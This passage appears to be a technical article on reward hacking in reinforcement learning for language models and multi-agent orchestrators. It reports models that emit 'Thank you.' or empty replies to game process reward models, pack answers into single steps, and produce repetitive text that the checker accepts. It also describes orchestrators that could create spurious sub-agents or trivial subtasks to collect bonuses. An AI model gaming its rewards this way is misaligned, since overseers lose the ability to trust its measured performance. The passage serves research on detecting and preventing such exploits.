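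Cheng and colleagues instead score a chain by its weakest step. Each step up to and including the weakest gets that step's score, and later steps get zero. Extra planning then adds no reward, and planning that leads to a mistake gets the mistake's low score. With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average test score reached 49.3.

Exploitation returned at about training step 270. Step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. The models had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Scoring by the weakest step removes the reward for padding an answer, but a reply with no mathematics has no weak step to lower its score. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for "Thank you." cannot account for the lack of a solution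 after it.

Cheng and colleagues got the best result by adding a reward for correct final answers on about 10 percent of the problems. Training remained stable and the average score rose to 53.3. A model trained with the same kind of reward and summed step scores still collapsed at training step 25. Another model, trained with weakest-step scoring, the correct-answer reward and doubled step rewards, failed at training step 365, after it began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct.

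In another exploit, one version of the training penalised answers with more steps, so the model put its whole answer into a single step. An agent can often raise a score that depends on the number of pieces in its work if it controls how that work is divided, as an orchestrator does when it chooses the number of subtasks.

In the teams that Zhang surveys, a method called MAPPA uses an AI evaluator to score every action the agents take, with reported gains on mathematics and data analysis. The same exploits seem possible in these teams. But Cheng and colleagues' measurements don't show how often a team would find them, or whether weakest-step scoring works as well when several agents write the steps.

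### A bonus for creating sub-agents

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a bonus that depends on exactly such a count. Its orchestrator can run many sub-agents at once, up to 100 according to Kimi's announcement of the model. An orchestrator in training may settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. It therefore adds two shaped rewards to the reward for the final result:

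reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + result

The first bonus encourages the orchestrator to try working in parallel. But an orchestrator could collect it by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which the report calls *spurious parallelism* and classes as reward hacking. The second bonus is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights on both bonuses fall to zero during training.

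The second bonus only partly prevents this exploit. Sub-agents with impossible or meaningless subtasks will often fail to finish, which lowers the bonus. But an orchestrator could also assign trivial subtasks, such as looking up the same fact ten times, and nearly all of them would finish. Withdrawing both bonuses by the end of training is the stronger safeguard, because the reward then depends only on the result.

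Kimi K2.5 also limits the time that a run may take, measured in *critical steps*:

critical steps = sum over stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 reduces this to 16. Adding ten sub-agents that each finish in two steps to the original three leaves the count at 31, so needless sub-agents neither save time nor use up any of the limit, although each one uses computing power. A designer who wants to discourage them would also have to limit or penalize total steps.

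The credit problem is simpler here because only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports as part of its environment. According to the paper, the sub-agents are kept fixed because whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each of them did. The drawback is that sub-agents can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator.

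Training must also assign credit to the orchestrator's decisions. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, observes informally that the credit for a decision to create a sub-agent is not identifiable, because a run in which the orchestrator created one does not show what would have happened otherwise. The survey also found no method, as of May 2026, that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

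On tasks that require searching for many items, the full system scored 79.0 percent on an accuracy measure, compared with 72.8 percent for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times faster. These results support the system as a whole, but the report doesn't compare it with a version that lacked the second bonus or give a figure for how often spurious parallelism occurred. It is also unclear whether the researchers saw this behaviour or only anticipated it, so the case is a warning with a plausible mechanism rather than measured exploitation.

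Researchers have measured behavior similar to serial collapse in a single model. *ParaVT* (2026) trained a model that could call several video tools in parallel, and its average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero within seven training steps. The paper labels this reward hacking. With a penalty for skipping the tools, the model kept calling them but still often failed to follow the required format. A fall in tool calls does not by itself show exploitation, since a model that answers equally well without tools is right to skip them.

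*SwarmBench* (August 2026) compared how well different models act as orchestrators. It measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much time running them in parallel saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. This pattern could come from leftover spurious parallelism or from uneven subtasks, which make the orchestrator wait for the slowest sub-agent, and the comparison does not show which.
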